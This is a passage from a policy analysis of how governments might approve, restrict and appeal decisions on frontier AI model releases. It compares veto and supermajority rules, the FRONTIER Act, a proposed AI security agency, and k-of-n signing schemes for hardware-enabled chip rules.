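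Ackerman (2004), writing about terrorism, proposed making emergency powers harder to renew over time. A president could act alone for a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60%, the following two 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman expected presidents to use the powers more cautiously because they would soon need their opponents' votes. He thought they would also be tempted to hide embarrassing facts, so he wanted opposition parties to control the oversight committees and see every document.

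The rising majority suits AI less well. Ackerman was worried about detention without the usual evidence, which does more harm the longer it lasts, while public panic fades. A model that can help make a weapon stays just as dangerous until somebody fixes its safeguards or improves defences against the weapon. Under his rule, a minority could eventually put the model back on sale with nothing fixed. It seems better to require one confirmation from a body that doesn't answer to the official who made the original decision, and to base later renewals on whether the danger remains.

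### Overrides, appeals and published reasons

An override lets a larger majority overrule a refusal. If four of five approvers can do so, the process is equivalent to the four-of-five rule. Compared with unanimity, it produces far fewer wrong blocks and slightly more wrong releases, and it is less open to capture by someone who wants a block. That comparison assumes all approvers are equally well informed. If only the lone objector could inspect the model's internal safeguards, the other four may be overruling the person with the best evidence. It would be sensible to require them to examine that evidence before they vote.

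Appeals can increase wrong releases because developers appeal only refusals. Suppose three approvers must agree, and a developer can take any refusal to a fourth body that judges the model afresh with the same error rates as each approver. The appeal cuts wrong blocks from 27% to 2.7%, but it raises wrong releases from 0.8% to 20.6% because the fourth body can overrule the other three on its own.

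An appeal does less damage if the reviewing body asks only whether the refusal was reasonable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the court would owe the department no deference. This protects developers better against a mistaken or captured department, but it also gives dangerous models more chances to return to the market.

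An appeal to more senior officials, as in the export-licensing ladder, doesn't reopen every refusal, but it gives little protection if the top official is captured.

Published reasons make stalling and capture easier to detect, give the developer something specific to fix, and give an appeal body something to review. But attackers can also use them to learn where a model is weak. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and to explain any redactions. Provisional orders would go to committees of Congress within three days, but the Secretary would not have to publish them. An order like the one in June could therefore remain secret from the public for its first 45 days, when outside scrutiny would be most useful.

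### Rasser's review agency

Rasser's proposal combines several of these rules. Congress would create an AI security agency around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, but with legal independence and protected funding. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release, with third-party validation and written findings. For an acute threat, it could impose a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review, but independent validation and a full written determination would have to follow within 30 days. Courts could review the agency's orders, which would lapse if it missed its deadlines.

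The remedies would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. A moderate increase in what misusers could do might require narrower access and better logging, and only an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order. Matching the remedy to the danger is probably the best part of the design. The deadlines alone would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, because a 30-day limit is longer than the 18 days it lasted. A requirement to patch the model while it stayed online might have avoided the shutdown.

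Rasser's rule that no restriction may persist without independent validation gives the validator a veto over lasting restrictions. This protects developers from a captured agency, but it also means the validator's mistakes can put a dangerous model back on the market, as in the 36% example. The real figure should be lower, because the validator would be checking one specific claim and would have the agency's evidence.

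Rasser argues that the agency could review a frontier model in 72 hours because it would already have test results from before the release. That is plausible for a reported jailbreak in a model the agency knows, but less convincing for a new kind of danger or a model whose first review was rushed.

Much therefore depends on staffing. Rasser says CAISI has about 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would need about $84 million a year. If orders lapse when the agency is late, models could return to the market because it is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a similar concern about another framework, in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers may release them if it misses the deadline. That requirement would be effective only to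 the extent that CAISI could keep up with every frontier release.

To resist capture, Rasser wants fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, limits on moving to industry jobs, public funding instead of fees, and a date by which Congress must renew the agency. All of these seem useful. He also wants several accredited evaluators to compete, but the banking evidence gives reason to doubt that this would help unless the agency assigns the evaluators.

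The FRONTIER Act would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Creating an agency would not do this by itself. But an order on other grounds might still be possible, and the June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models.

A rival bill would give a similar power to a different department, Homeland Security. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department could order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control, with fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that refuse. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, either department might claim the power to stop a model on its own. Congress may also pass neither bill. Arnold and Amdur were still urging it to act on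 2 December in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (2026).

### A veto for every state, or k of n

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* examines a version of the problem in which no president or court has authority over the approvers. It describes AI chips that would accept new rules only if the required states had signed them electronically. In the basic design, every approver must sign, and each set of rules expires after a period such as three months so that everyone has to install the next one.

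Expiry would normally give each state enormous power, because refusing to sign would eventually lock every chip. Under the paper's proposal, a majority can therefore extend the current rules when the approvers can't agree on new ones. This prevents one state from using the threat of a lockout to force concessions from the others, but if there are only three approvers, two can still threaten the third. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

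The alternative to unanimity is to adopt rules with *k* of *n* votes. Suppose five states each independently support a needed restriction with probability 0.8. The restriction would pass 33% of the time under unanimity and 74% of the time under a four-of-five rule. But four states could also pass a rule that slowed down only the chips used by the fifth. The paper predicts that major states will insist on having enough votes to block new rules on their own. It gives that number as *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few. If seven of ten votes can pass a rule, a state with three votes can't stop the other seven, so it needs four.

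A high H has the opposite implication here from the one it has for a single release. When every state can veto stricter rules, the state most willing to take risks sets the limit, and adding states can only loosen it. Someone who fears catastrophe should therefore want few vetoes over tightening the rules and many over loosening them. Requiring four of five votes to tighten and unanimity to loosen would achieve this, though a state that expects to be outvoted would resist it. The paper's fallback, stricter baseline rules for any state that rejects an update, would reduce the conflict. But it would be hard to build into early chips, and major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

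### Whether invented numbers help

A critic could object that the arithmetic makes a political disagreement look technical. Setting H means comparing deaths, lost sales and national advantage on a single scale, and the people who gain from a release may not be the ones a disaster would hurt. An official who already wants three vetoes can choose an H of 60 and present the result as analysis. The figure of 48 also looks far more exact than the guesses it is based on.

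The objection is right about precision and about who bears the harm. Nobody can use an average to decide whether a hospital's patients should accept a risk so that programmers can have a better assistant. Writing any of these thresholds into law would be a mistake.

People who argue about the number of vetoes are already making these assumptions, and the calculation makes them explicit. In the basic case, someone who demands five unanimous approvers must believe that H is at least 974, or at least 1,948 if the approvers share blind spots half the time. Someone who thinks one approver is enough must believe that H is below 11, that dangerous models are very rare, or that extra approvers would add little. Others can then challenge that belief. Some conclusions hold despite the disagreement about H. For example, a two-of-three vote is better than a single approver, provided the reviewers are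 about equally good.

A rule that leaves out the numbers still requires a judgement about H. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private verifiers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill doesn't say how to weigh benefits against harms, so two verifiers could read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions because one valued the benefits more highly. Unless verifiers had to state the weights they used, a developer choosing between them might be the only one who knew the weights differed.
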